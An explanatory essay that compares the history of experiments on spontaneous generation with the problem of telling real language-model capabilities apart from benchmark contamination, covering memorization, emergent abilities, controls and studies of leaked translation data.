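# Telling New AI Capabilities from Leaked Test Data, with the Spontaneous Generation Experiments as a Guide

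## Why a high test score has two possible explanations

Researchers learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by testing it. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with known answers. A model may score well because it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may also score well because the questions and answers were in the text its developer trained it on, which researchers call contamination. Contamination is usually hard to rule out, because developers train on a large share of the public internet and most benchmarks are posted there.

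The dispute over spontaneous generation had the same form. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, experimenters saw maggots appear in meat and microbes appear in boiled broth. Either life had arisen there from lifeless matter, or eggs or germs had got in unnoticed. Both explanations predicted the same result, so the experimenters could make progress only by controlling what entered the meat or broth.

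A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a real fault and the code from before it was fixed. It must write a repair that passes a set of tests it cannot see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had released the benchmark, no longer reports scores on it. One of its models, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

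All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. A model can recall the answers to some tasks and solve others through real skill, and readers can't tell from the published percentage how many it solved each way.

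### From collected text to a score

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In pretraining, the first stage, a program cuts collected text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and works through it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then shifts the parameters so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as a sum over positions in the text:

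loss = −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Later stages train the model further, for example on instructions paired with good answers.

Suppose the training text contains a mathematics problem followed by its worked solution. The model's parameters may come to encode a method that produces this solution and others like it, or they may store the passage itself. Either way, the loss on that passage falls. A method also helps with other passages, but the loss formula has no term that rewards understanding itself.

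Memorization is storing training text so that a model can reproduce it or use it to answer a question, while generalization is success on a task when neither the answer nor a near equivalent was in the training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates a simple sign of memorization with a question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The question contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and continues with exactly the remaining words, the question was very probably in its training data. The model may still get the answer wrong, because it may have stored the question without the answer.

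An evaluator gives the model each item, checks the output against an answer key or by running tests on it, and reports the accuracy, which is the share of items the model got right. The accuracy doesn't show how the model arrived at any answer.

### How test items get into the text

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions, their answers, or equivalent text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways this happens, only one of which is deliberate. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, pick up the benchmark's files from a public repository. They also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that restate the problems. People who assemble instruction data for the later stages of training include questions and answers that resemble a benchmark's. Some developers add the test items on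 purpose to climb a leaderboard.

Removing the original file does little about copies. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe how a newly released benchmark soon appears in other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A model can also pick up test items through distillation, in which a developer trains it on another model's outputs. If that other model has absorbed a benchmark, some of the items may pass to the model being trained. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that this can happen even with benchmarks whose makers restrict access.

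Test items can also reach training data through synthetic data, which is text that a program has written for use in training. Developers often generate rewordings of existing text to have more of it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, note that such pipelines make reworded duplicates on purpose, and a test item in the source material would be reworded too. They also point out that equivalent text can appear without a leak. For example, two people who set a short programming exercise may well invent the same one.

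### Abilities that appear suddenly

It became more pressing to ask what a score measures when researchers began to report abilities that nobody had forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models performed at chance and larger ones far above it. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. An ability is called emergent when larger or longer-trained models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' scores did not predict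 it. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the evaluator gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its accuracy is about p to the fifth power. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy goes from 0.03 to 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, which looks nearly flat on a graph at first and then rises steeply. The average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls linearly, from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general case, in which a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale becomes a step because the benchmark records only whether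 it exceeds a threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores came from the choice of metric. They rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed changing, which gives partial credit, instead of by accuracy, and the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

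The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps in ability but not others, and this view fits the evidence best. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit per token is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark during training. This continuous measure still began to rise sharply once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. Chance in training also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models that differed only in their random starting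 conditions fell into separate clusters of success and failure, again under a continuous metric.

Contamination can produce either a smooth or an abrupt rise in scores. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored fixed outputs, so their comparison did not vary what the models had seen in training. Using a continuous metric based on the probability of the correct token does not remove the problem, because training on a leaked item raises that probability. Wei and colleagues cite findings that larger models memorize more of their training data, so scores on a leaked benchmark could rise with model size even if the underlying ability did not improve. They remark that developers had not explicitly included the emergent tasks in pretraining, but crawlers could still have picked up test items by accident. They left the relation between emergent tasks and similar training data to future work.

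### What the score leaves unknown

A little algebra makes the difficulty precise. Let f be the share of a benchmark's items that the model has memorized, p_m its accuracy on those items, and p_g its accuracy on the rest, where it has to generalize. Then

observed accuracy = f × p_m + (1 − f) × p_g

Suppose a model has memorized 30% of the test items (f = 0.3) and answers 95% of those correctly (p_m = 0.95), but only 50% of the rest (p_g = 0.5). The memorized items contribute 0.285 to its score and the rest contribute 0.35, so its leaderboard score is 0.635. If the memorized items are on average as hard as the others, the model would score about 0.5 on fresh questions of the same kind, and memorization has added 13.5 percentage points.

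An evaluator has to run the calculation backwards, and there it fails. Solving for the quantity of interest gives p_g = (observed accuracy − f × p_m) / (1 − f), and of the three numbers on the right the evaluator knows only the first. Very different models fit the same result:

| Share memorized (f) | Accuracy on memorized items (p_m) | Accuracy on the rest (p_g) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
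| 0 | – | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.564 | 0.635 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.635 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.635 |

On a multiple-choice test with four options, the last row describes a model that guesses whenever it has not memorized the question. If memorization never lowers accuracy, the observed score alone gives only an upper limit on p_g. An estimate of f narrows the range. If f is 0.3, p_g is at least 0.479, even if the model recalls every memorized item perfectly. On a test made only of items the model cannot have seen, f is zero and the score equals p_g.

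The equation also applies to emergence. When a score jumps between a small model and a large one, the cause may be an increase in p_g, f, or both.

A model may have seen far more test items in training than it retained, so f is not the share of items in the training data. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented programming tasks that depended on a private fact, trained models on the facts for half of the tasks, and repeated each record 32 times. On tasks where guessing gives 25 percent, exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, a real effect but far from full recall. A model may also memorize an item it could have solved anyway. Singh observes that even a word-for-word answer does not show whether the model got it right through ability or prior access. If the memorized items are the easy ones, the true inflation is smaller than the 13.5 points in the example.

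### Degrees of exposure

The algebra treats every item as either memorized or new, but real training data can expose a model to an item in different degrees. It helps to distinguish training on the exact item, on a semantic duplicate of it, and on the same kind of task.

With the exact item, the test question stands in the training data word for word, perhaps with its answer.

A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. For example, the problem about Jerica's age could reappear in French or with other names and the same numbers, and a program could reappear in another programming language. Searches of real training data have found many such duplicates. Rewording a task does not always remove the advantage of having seen it. When Singh paraphrased the test tasks after training, the gain from exposure was about as large as before.

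A model can practice on the same kind of task without training on a copy of any test item. A developer might train it on thousands of other school mathematics problems, or on questions in MMLU's four-option format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such training is not malpractice and is probably unavoidable, although it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" when a model improves on rewordings and on other items typical of a benchmark, but no further.

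Nobody defends training on the exact test items, but whether the other two degrees count as leakage depends on what the test is for. A benchmark of factual knowledge is meant to measure whether a model has learned the facts, so a history book that states the answer to a test question is ordinary study material. On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, however, a reworded solution in the training data supplies the steps that the model was supposed to find, so a correct answer is no longer evidence of reasoning. Practice is harder to classify. Training on invoices is legitimate preparation if a company wants to know how well a model will handle routine invoices, but it weakens the inference if a researcher uses the same score to predict how the model will cope with unfamiliar work.

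Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own work. Developers may now prefer to include every common task in the training data rather than aim for success on unfamiliar ones, in which case shallow generalization could be all that users need. They grant that this position is reasonable but ask those who hold it to say so openly, and they doubt that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks would be equivalent to handling new ones. They also warn against treating contamination as proof that progress is illusory, because they think recent benchmark gains reflect both real improvement and test material accumulated in the training data.

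GPT-5.2's knowledge of "edit_only" can count as a capability or as leaked test data, depending on what the score is used to predict. The parameter belongs to Django, a widely used web framework whose release notes are public. A programmer who wants help with Django would be glad that the model was trained on them. But a firm that wants to predict how the model will repair its own unpublished code should discount the pass, because the training data contained no release notes for that code.

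## The controls that settled the spontaneous generation dispute

Experimenters took about two hundred years to build the controls needed to find out whether life arose in meat and broth or got in from outside. A control is a comparison case that differs from the tested case only in the suspected cause. Schickore (2024), in *Controlled Experiments*, suggests that an intervention without controls is arguably not a genuine experiment, and adds that experiments on living things are very hard to control.

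Thomas Huxley, an English biologist who opposed spontaneous generation, gave an influential account of the early experiments in *Biogenesis and Abiogenesis* (1870), an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He told the story as a steady advance. The historian James Strick shows in *Pasteur & Tyndall on Spontaneous Generation* that later textbooks copied this version, and that many contemporaries found the famous experiments less decisive than the textbooks suggest.

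### Redi's gauze

Francesco Redi, an Italian physician and naturalist, published his experiments on meat in 1668. Maggots appeared in the jars he left open and not in the jars he sealed. The comparison was weak because a seal keeps out air as well as flies, and a believer in spontaneous generation could reply that the meat needed air to produce maggots. Redi therefore covered other jars with fine gauze, which let air in. The meat rotted as before, but no maggots appeared on it. The smell attracted flies, which laid eggs on the gauze, and the eggs hatched into maggots there.

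The gauze kept out much less than the seal had. The air, heat and rotting were the same as in an open jar, so the maggots had to come from something solid and too big to pass through the mesh, and the eggs showed that it was flies.

Redi had settled little beyond the origin of maggots in meat. He thought living plants produced the grubs inside galls, and that parasites arose in a similar way inside animals. He had guessed that insects might put the grubs in the galls, but he judged the evidence insufficient. Other naturalists traced the gall grubs to insect eggs in the first half of the eighteenth century, but the origin of parasitic worms remained in dispute until the nineteenth. Gauze also could not keep out anything small enough to pass through it.

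### Boiling and sealing

The best microscopes of the mid-eighteenth century magnified about 400 times, Huxley notes, and many microbes are no more than a forty-thousandth of an inch across. A microbe of that size in broth would have looked like a speck a hundredth of an inch wide. Experimenters had no hope of seeing its germs, as they called the seeds or eggs it might grow from, so they tried to kill them instead.

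John Needham, an English naturalist, tried this in 1745. He reasoned that germs could come only from the steeped plant or animal matter, the water, or the air above it, and that heat would destroy them all. He boiled an infusion, corked the vessel, sealed the cork with mastic (a resin) and heaped hot ashes around the vessel to heat the air inside. If the microscopic creatures found in infusions came only from germs, the liquid should have stayed clear, but given enough time they always appeared. His collaborator, the French naturalist Buffon, explained this result with a theory that living things consisted of indestructible living molecules, which death set free. By this theory, the molecules in a piece of beef were still alive after the ox had died.

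Lazzaro Spallanzani, an Italian priest and naturalist, thought that air might have leaked past the cork in Needham's work and that the heating might have been too weak. In the 1760s he melted the glass necks of his flasks shut and exposed the flasks to boiling water, for three-quarters of an hour by Huxley's account. The *Abstract of Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*, an American account from 1877, gives a quarter of an hour. Nothing grew unless the flasks were later open to the air.

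The textbook chapter *Spontaneous Generation* records Needham's reply that such long boiling had destroyed a "life force" in the broth, and that the sealed neck kept any new life force out. Opening the flask could not refute him, because it let in germs and fresh air together. The objection became more serious late in the century, when chemists discovered oxygen and came to think that life required it. The heat might have spoiled the oxygen in Spallanzani's flasks, or the organic matter in the broth. Huxley concedes that Spallanzani had refuted Needham's argument without proving his own.

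### Giving the broth its air back

A fair test now had to supply air with its oxygen intact. In Germany in 1836 and 1837, Schulze and Schwann let air reach boiled infusions only after it had passed through strong sulphuric acid or red-hot glass tubes. Both treatments destroy organic matter floating in the air without changing the proportion of oxygen. Nothing grew until they exposed the same infusions to ordinary air. Life then appeared quickly, which showed that the boiled infusions could still support it.

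Later experimenters disagreed about whether these results were accurate. Even if they were, they showed only that the acid or the heat had removed something that growth required, which could have been a germ, a gas or a vapour.

Two more experiments used barriers to narrow down the cause of the growth. In 1843 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann Helmholtz separated a rotting liquid from a fresh one with a membrane that let fluids through and stopped solids. The fresh liquid took up the products of decay, but it did not rot in the usual way and no organisms appeared in it. The cause of the growth was therefore neither a gas nor a freely mixing fluid. In 1854 Schroeder and Dusch gave boiled infusions air filtered through cotton wool, which Huxley compares to many layers of very fine gauze. The infusions stayed clear, except for milk and egg yolk. Huxley mentions these exceptions only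 in a parenthesis, but they were a hint that something was wrong with the boiling.

### Pouchet's mercury and Pasteur's flasks

In December 1858 Félix-Archimède Pouchet, director of the natural history museum in Rouen, reported contrary results to the French Academy of Sciences. He had put a boiling-hot infusion into a boiling-hot apparatus and supplied artificial air instead of atmospheric air. Mould appeared within eight days, and Pouchet asked where it had come from if germs came from the atmosphere.

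Louis Pasteur, then a chemist in his thirties, attributed Pouchet's result to dust in the trough of unpurified mercury he had worked over. According to *The Life Work of Pasteur*, an 1885 review of a biography by Pasteur's son-in-law and so hardly a neutral source, Pasteur granted that Pouchet had been careful about everything he had thought of. In a darkened lecture room, Pasteur used a beam of light to show the audience the dust in the air, and explained that mercury collects such dust from the day it leaves the mine. When he repeated the experiment without this source of error, nothing grew.

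Another of Pouchet's experiments had a more obvious fault. *La correspondance de F.-A. Pouchet avec les membres de l'Académie des Sciences* (Raynaud, 1999) describes Pouchet's attempt to repeat Schulze's work with acid-washed air. On the twenty-fourth day, mould appeared in the flask that received the washed air, but not in the flask left open to the room. Both theories predicted growth in the open flask, so the comparison had failed and the experiment could not count for either side.

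Pasteur also gathered positive evidence for germs. He drew air through cotton wool, examined the wool under a microscope and found bodies that looked like germs among the trapped particles. He then sowed them in a suitable liquid and they grew. Strick reports that two British doctors, Gilbert Child and John Hughes Bennett, criticized Pasteur for using low magnifications. But the sowing did not depend on how well he could see.

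A critic could still say that the wool had changed the air in some hidden way, so Pasteur did without it. He drew the neck of a flask into a long, thin tube, bent it downwards, boiled the liquid inside, and heated the tube to kill any germs in the air that entered as the flask cooled. He then left the neck open. Air that was neither filtered nor chemically treated remained in contact with the air in the flask, but particles settled in the bend because, as Huxley put it, germs "cannot fall upwards". The liquid stayed clear for months. It clouded within days if Pasteur broke off the neck or tipped the flask so that the trapped particles reached the liquid.

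This answered the old objection to Spallanzani, because the clear flask had oxygen and the growth after tipping showed that boiling had not ruined the broth. The experiment did not show that boiling would sterilize every kind of broth, including the hay infusions Pouchet used.

### Why some flasks should stay clear

Pouchet and his allies objected that if germs caused all this growth, the air would have to be thick with them, because growth occurred wherever anyone left broth standing. Pasteur replied that germs were common but unevenly spread. The two theories therefore predicted different results for sterile flasks opened to the air. If air itself brings lifeless matter to life, every flask should grow something, whereas if germs are responsible, only some should.

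Pasteur did not use this calculation, but it shows the difference. Suppose germs drift independently and an open flask catches m of them on average. The share of flasks that catch none is e^(−m). In dusty air with m = 3, about 5 percent stay clear. With m = 1 the share is about 37 percent, and in clean air with m = 0.2 it is about 82 percent. If air alone were enough to cause growth, no flask would stay clear anywhere.

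Pasteur's results fitted the germ theory. He compared flasks of air from different heights in a mountain region and found fewer germs the higher he went. Two flasks opened in the same place could also differ, which an opponent who blamed some quality of mountain air could not explain.

The test also made a single clear flask of untreated air a counterexample to the claim that air is sufficient. Otherwise, as Strick observes, believers in spontaneous generation could cite one tube full of life against a hundred clear ones, since the hundred might have lacked the right conditions. As a final test, Pasteur offered to collect a flask of air that produced nothing, wherever the Academy liked. Pierre Flourens, the Academy's permanent secretary, had already made up his mind and said, "To doubt still is not to comprehend the question."

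### Germs that survive boiling

There was still good reason to doubt, because organisms sometimes grew in boiled liquids that nobody seemed to have contaminated afterwards. Every experiment since Needham's had relied on heat to kill whatever was in the liquid, and after Pasteur's work most experimenters believed that a few minutes' boiling was enough, or in some cases heating to 110°C. Opponents of spontaneous generation usually blamed the growth on bad technique. Crellin, in *The Problem of Heat Resistance of Micro-Organisms in the British Spontaneous Generation Controversies*, considers this partly fair but too sweeping, because the three main British supporters of the doctrine, Child, Bennett and Henry Charlton Bastian, seem to have taken great care.

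By 1865, Child had passed heated air into boiling infusions and found that organisms still grew. He wrote that either they had arisen spontaneously or germs could survive boiling, in which case Pasteur and Pouchet were both relying on a false principle. He declined to choose. In America, Jeffries Wyman got growth in beef extract that he had boiled for four hours. Huxley found it far easier to believe that germs were unexpectedly resistant to heat than that dead matter could arrange itself into familiar living bodies. He was right, but he had no experiment to support him and, as Crellin notes, he looked biased.

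Bastian tried to measure what heat kills by putting microbes into solutions of simple salts, and found that ten minutes at 140°F (60°C) always prevented growth. Later he heated infusions of hay and turnip to the same temperature, and growth did appear in them. Based on the salt results, he assumed that the heat had killed everything in the infusions too, and he credited the new growth to organic matter that the heat had left intact. The results could also have meant that microbes survive heat better in some liquids than in others.

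Other attempts were inconclusive too. Crace Calvert heated sealed tubes of microbes for half an hour and usually found life after 300°F (about 150°C) but not after 400°F. Critics on both sides objected that he had not properly shown the survivors were alive. John Burdon Sanderson, a physiologist known for careful work, then watched some of Bastian's experiments and confirmed that infusions boiled for five to ten minutes could swarm with bacteria, so nobody could easily dismiss Bastian as clumsy any longer. In 1874 William Roberts, a Manchester physician, showed that the heating time needed for sterilization depended on the liquid, and concluded that some germs survive boiling in certain liquids.

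The survivors were spores, a dormant and very tough stage in the life of some microbes. In 1876 the German botanist Ferdinand Cohn traced the growth in boiled hay infusions to one species, *Bacillus subtilis*. He observed that it formed spores and indicated that the spores survived the boiling.

The physicist John Tyndall learned the same thing when his own experiments failed. He came to the subject through optics. In *Essays on the Floating-Matter of the Air* (1882), Tyndall describes how a strong beam of light revealed dust in air that looked clean. The dust vanished when he passed the air over a flame, so he concluded that it was organic. In 1876 he reported that boiled infusions stayed sterile in air free of particles. When he repeated the work, life appeared in infusions that should have stayed clear. He took further precautions and tried again in Kew Gardens and on the roof of his institution.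 He eventually traced much of the trouble to old, dry hay, whose germs had dried and hardened. One infusion still produced life after eight hours at the temperature of boiling water. He also showed that the tough germs were in the liquid, not in the air or on the glass above it.

Bastian was delighted. *The Germ Theory Controversy*, a journal report of September 1877, quotes his letter to a newspaper, in which he pointed out that Tyndall now agreed that organisms often grew in boiled infusions, and that the two men disputed only the interpretation.

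Tyndall's new method of sterilizing did much to settle the dispute. He repeatedly heated an infusion briefly and let it stand. Brief heating kills active microbes but not spores. While the liquid stands, spores germinate and lose their protection, and the next heating kills them before they can form new ones. Tyndall reported that this sterilized even the most resistant infusions in a hundredth of the time continuous boiling needed.

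This result is difficult to explain if the broth itself generates life. On Bastian's theory, heat prevents growth by damaging the organic matter, so less heat should leave the broth more fertile. The germ theory explains why a few short heatings can sterilize the broth when hours of boiling fail. Lodge (1905) noted that Tyndall's gentle heating also avoided an objection dating back to Needham, that strong heat destroys the liquid's capacity for life. Lodge thought this objection had some force.

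In one more successful experiment, Bastian boiled acid urine in a flask that also held a small sealed tube of potash, then broke the tube to make the urine alkaline, and organisms grew. The result surprised Pasteur and his followers, but they eventually had to accept it. Spores again explained the growth, so Bastian was still wrong about spontaneous generation, but he had exposed a real fault in his opponents' method. Pasteur and his colleague Chamberland concluded that reliable sterilization required about 115°C.

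Crellin judged that by the end of the 1870s the theory could no longer withstand informed scrutiny. But Bastian held to it until he died in 1915, and Strick found a textbook from 1885 that accepted the germ theory of disease, yet did not mention Tyndall in its pages on spores and still told readers that boiling for ten minutes would kill spores.

### Evidence or politics?

Historians disagree about why Pasteur won in France. Farley and Geison (1974), in *Science, Politics and Spontaneous Generation in Nineteenth Century France*, argued that he owed his success more to political and ideological support than to better experiments. In their view, Pouchet's work was as valid as Pasteur's, and the Academy missed or chose to ignore Pasteur's breaches of scientific method. France under Napoleon III was conservative and Catholic, and many people associated spontaneous generation with materialism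 and evolution. Farley and Geison also pointed to the jury for the Academy's prize for work on the question. After two members dropped out and were replaced, every juror was unfavourable to spontaneous generation.

*Experimental Method and Spontaneous Generation* (Roll-Hansen, 1979) opposed this reading. Roll-Hansen has since argued that the Academy was judging how well particular experiments had been done, not general theories about life, and that it rightly preferred Pasteur on that basis.

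Raynaud, who consulted Pouchet's letters, dates the award of the Academy's prize to 29 December 1862, though accounts differ on when the Academy set it up. Pouchet had entered but withdrew after one juror, the zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards, told him he would vote for Pasteur because he had seen Pasteur's experiments and found them convincing. Pouchet and two colleagues from Toulouse then demanded a second commission, which the Academy appointed in January 1864. The commission agreed to their request to wait until June, against Pasteur's wishes. In June they refused to perform their experiments, claiming that Pasteur had arranged the proceedings. The commission watched only Pasteur's experiments and certified his results in February 1865.

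The letters also show that Pouchet was well connected. Flourens, who sat on both commissions, and the embryologist Victor Coste, who sat on the first, wrote to him as friends. Raynaud also found that a flattering letter to Pouchet, signed with the name of the zoologist Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, was in Pouchet's own disguised handwriting and full of his favourite phrases. The letter implied that Pouchet's work had inspired the prize. Raynaud concludes that Pouchet had doctored a genuine letter.

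This refutes the idea that Pasteur's friends packed the commissions. It is weaker evidence against Farley and Geison's point about the jury, since someone could like Pouchet and still have rejected spontaneous generation in advance. The forgery is evidence about Pouchet's honesty, but not about what grew in his flasks.

Pouchet's own views weaken the religious explanation. *A Contribution to the Pasteur-Pouchet Controversy* (Piccolomini d'Aragona, 2023) shows that he defended spontaneous generation as compatible with Christian doctrine and rejected evolution. Raynaud adds that several histories sympathetic to Pouchet depend on a 1907 account by one of Pouchet's pupils, just as the heroic version of Pasteur goes back to Pasteur's son-in-law.

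The hardest question is why microbes grew in Pouchet's boiled hay. Some historians, including Farley and Geison, credit Pouchet with results that pointed towards heat-resistant *Bacillus subtilis*. Raynaud replies that Pouchet's pupil also reported growth in material heated to 200 or 250°C, which no microbe survives, so germs must have entered from outside. Both explanations may be right, for different flasks. Pouchet stayed away from the commission in 1864, but if he had boiled hay in front of it, microbes might well have grown, twelve years before Cohn described the spores.

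So the official French verdict came too early, and prejudice may have contributed. But evidence settled the longer dispute, since French politics can't explain why experimenters in Britain went on arguing until the late 1870s, or why the argument faded once they understood spores.

### Five rules and their AI counterparts

The history yields five rules, and each has a counterpart in the testing of language models.

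An experimenter should block the contaminant but keep every condition that the rival theory needs. Spallanzani sealed his flasks, which kept out germs but also fresh air, so his opponents could argue that spontaneous generation needed the air. Pasteur answered that objection with bent-necked flasks that let air in but trapped germs. An AI evaluator who writes fresh questions blocks the leak, but if those questions are harder, a model may score lower on them even if it hadn't memorized the public ones. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a private test set matched in difficulty to the public one.

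The experimenter should also add the contaminant on purpose, since a flask may stay clear either because no germ got in or because the liquid could not have fed one. Huxley describes three flasks of the same boiled solution. He plugs the first with cotton wool, leaves the second open, and adds a drop of liquid full of bacteria to the third. The third turns milky in a couple of days, the open one does so sooner or later, and the plugged one stays clear. The third flask is a positive control, a case in which the suspected cause is deliberately present, to show that the test would detect it. Researchers do the same with AI when they train otherwise identical models with and without the leaked text.

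A good test needs a prediction on which the theories differ. Cloudy broth fitted both spontaneous generation and contamination, just as a high benchmark score fits both a new capability and leaked test data. Pasteur's opened flasks could separate the first pair of explanations. Questions written after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no text is supposed to have entered its training data, can separate the second. If the model had relied on memorized answers, its accuracy should fall on the newer questions. Problems that nobody had solved are a stronger test, since there was no answer to leak.

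Nobody should trust sterilization without testing it. For more than a century, experimenters on both sides assumed that boiling killed everything. A developer who deletes exact copies of test questions from the training data makes a similar assumption, but reworded copies survive the deletion, as spores survived boiling. Searches for semantic duplicates can check for these copies. Canary strings, unique random strings placed in test files, can reveal whether the training data still includes a file the developer meant to exclude.

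The last rule is to find what carried the contamination in. Redi saw the eggs on the gauze, and Pasteur found germs in the cotton wool. An AI researcher can similarly search the training data for the test items. Pasteur also sowed the germs to see whether they would grow, and a researcher who finds a test question in the training data still has to show that it affected the score.

### Where the comparison fails

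Microbes do not arise spontaneously in broth, so experimenters could eventually attribute every cloudy flask to germs that had got in. Huxley did so before he had the evidence. An AI evaluator who attributed every correct answer to leaked test data would often be wrong, because language models do generalize.

Leakage also comes in degrees. A single germ can multiply and cloud a whole flask within days, but a leaked question mostly helps a model answer that question and, as Singh's experiment showed, may not help much. Paraphrased questions and practice on similar problems have no close equivalent in the flask experiments.

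It is also hard to remove test answers from training data without losing useful material. Pasteur could keep dust out of a broth and leave its nutrients in place, but a worked solution may teach a method the model should learn and also reveal the answer to a test question, so deleting it removes both.

Pasteur also filled and boiled his own flasks, but outside testers receive a finished model from a company that rarely lets them see the training data, let alone change it. They can write private questions, or wait for new ones, without anyone's permission. But they usually need the developer's help to search the data, check the filter or retrain the model with the leaked text put back, unless they work with small or fully open models.

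## Apparent new abilities traced to the training data

Researchers have traced several abilities that surprised them to text in the training data. To find out how much of an ability that text explains, they can remove the text from the data or test the model on something the text can't help with. They have done this fairly well for translation, but they still disagree about the result for mathematics.

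### "English" models that knew other languages

By 2021 several teams had reported that models trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages, which suggested that the models had learned something about language in general. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked whether the training text really was all English. They ran a language-identification program over six text collections commonly used to train English models. Less than 1 percent of the text was non-English, but they estimated that this came to between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in each collection. Some remained even in C4, a web collection whose makers had tried to keep only English.

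Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested three English models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5) in more than 50 languages. One task was to label each word's part of speech. On German and Portuguese, T5 did better than a version of BERT deliberately trained on many languages. For RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the amount of training text in a language and the model's performance in it was between 0.51 and 0.69, depending on the task. The correlation was weaker for BERT (0.26 to 0.37) and T5 (0.13). They attributed this to the vocabularies of BERT and T5, which replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

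This refuted the claim that the models had never seen the other languages. It did not show how much of the ability came from the foreign text, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain a model on text verified to be entirely English. They thought it nearly impossible to obtain enough such text, since automatic filters make mistakes and nobody can check that much by hand. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because the languages that appear most often in English collections tend to share an alphabet and many words with English. Even if the foreign text was essential, no single foreign language made up more than 0.15 percent of RoBERTa's training data, so the model probably applied a good deal of what it had learned from English.

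### The translations in PaLM's training data

PaLM, which Google announced in 2022, could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched its 780 billion tokens of training text for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. They split long documents into pieces and found that 1.4 percent of all documents and pieces were bilingual, and at least 0.34 percent contained a sentence with its translation. They found over 30 million such pairs, including thousands for even the rarest of the 44 languages.

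The pairs were good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained a separate French-to-English translator on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. A translator trained on the same number of pairs from a standard dataset scored 38.1.

They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of PaLM's training text, rather than retraining PaLM itself, which has 540 billion. They then trained the models again after replacing the passages that contained translations, about 0.5 percent of the sample, with other bilingual text. On translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt, the smaller model's score fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the larger model's fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely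 on English still scored 17.3, although it could handle only languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the filter had probably missed some foreign text.

So the larger model depended less on the translations, perhaps because larger models need fewer examples or because they learn more from the traces that filters miss. Nobody has measured the effect at PaLM's full size.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a cleaner version of the removal experiment. They trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, each on English and one of French, German or Spanish. When they removed every document they identified as bilingual, about 2 percent of the text, the average BLEU score for translation fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3 percent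 of the text, raised the score to 20.2. Documents that mixed two languages without translating were five times as common, but putting those back instead raised the score only to 12.4.

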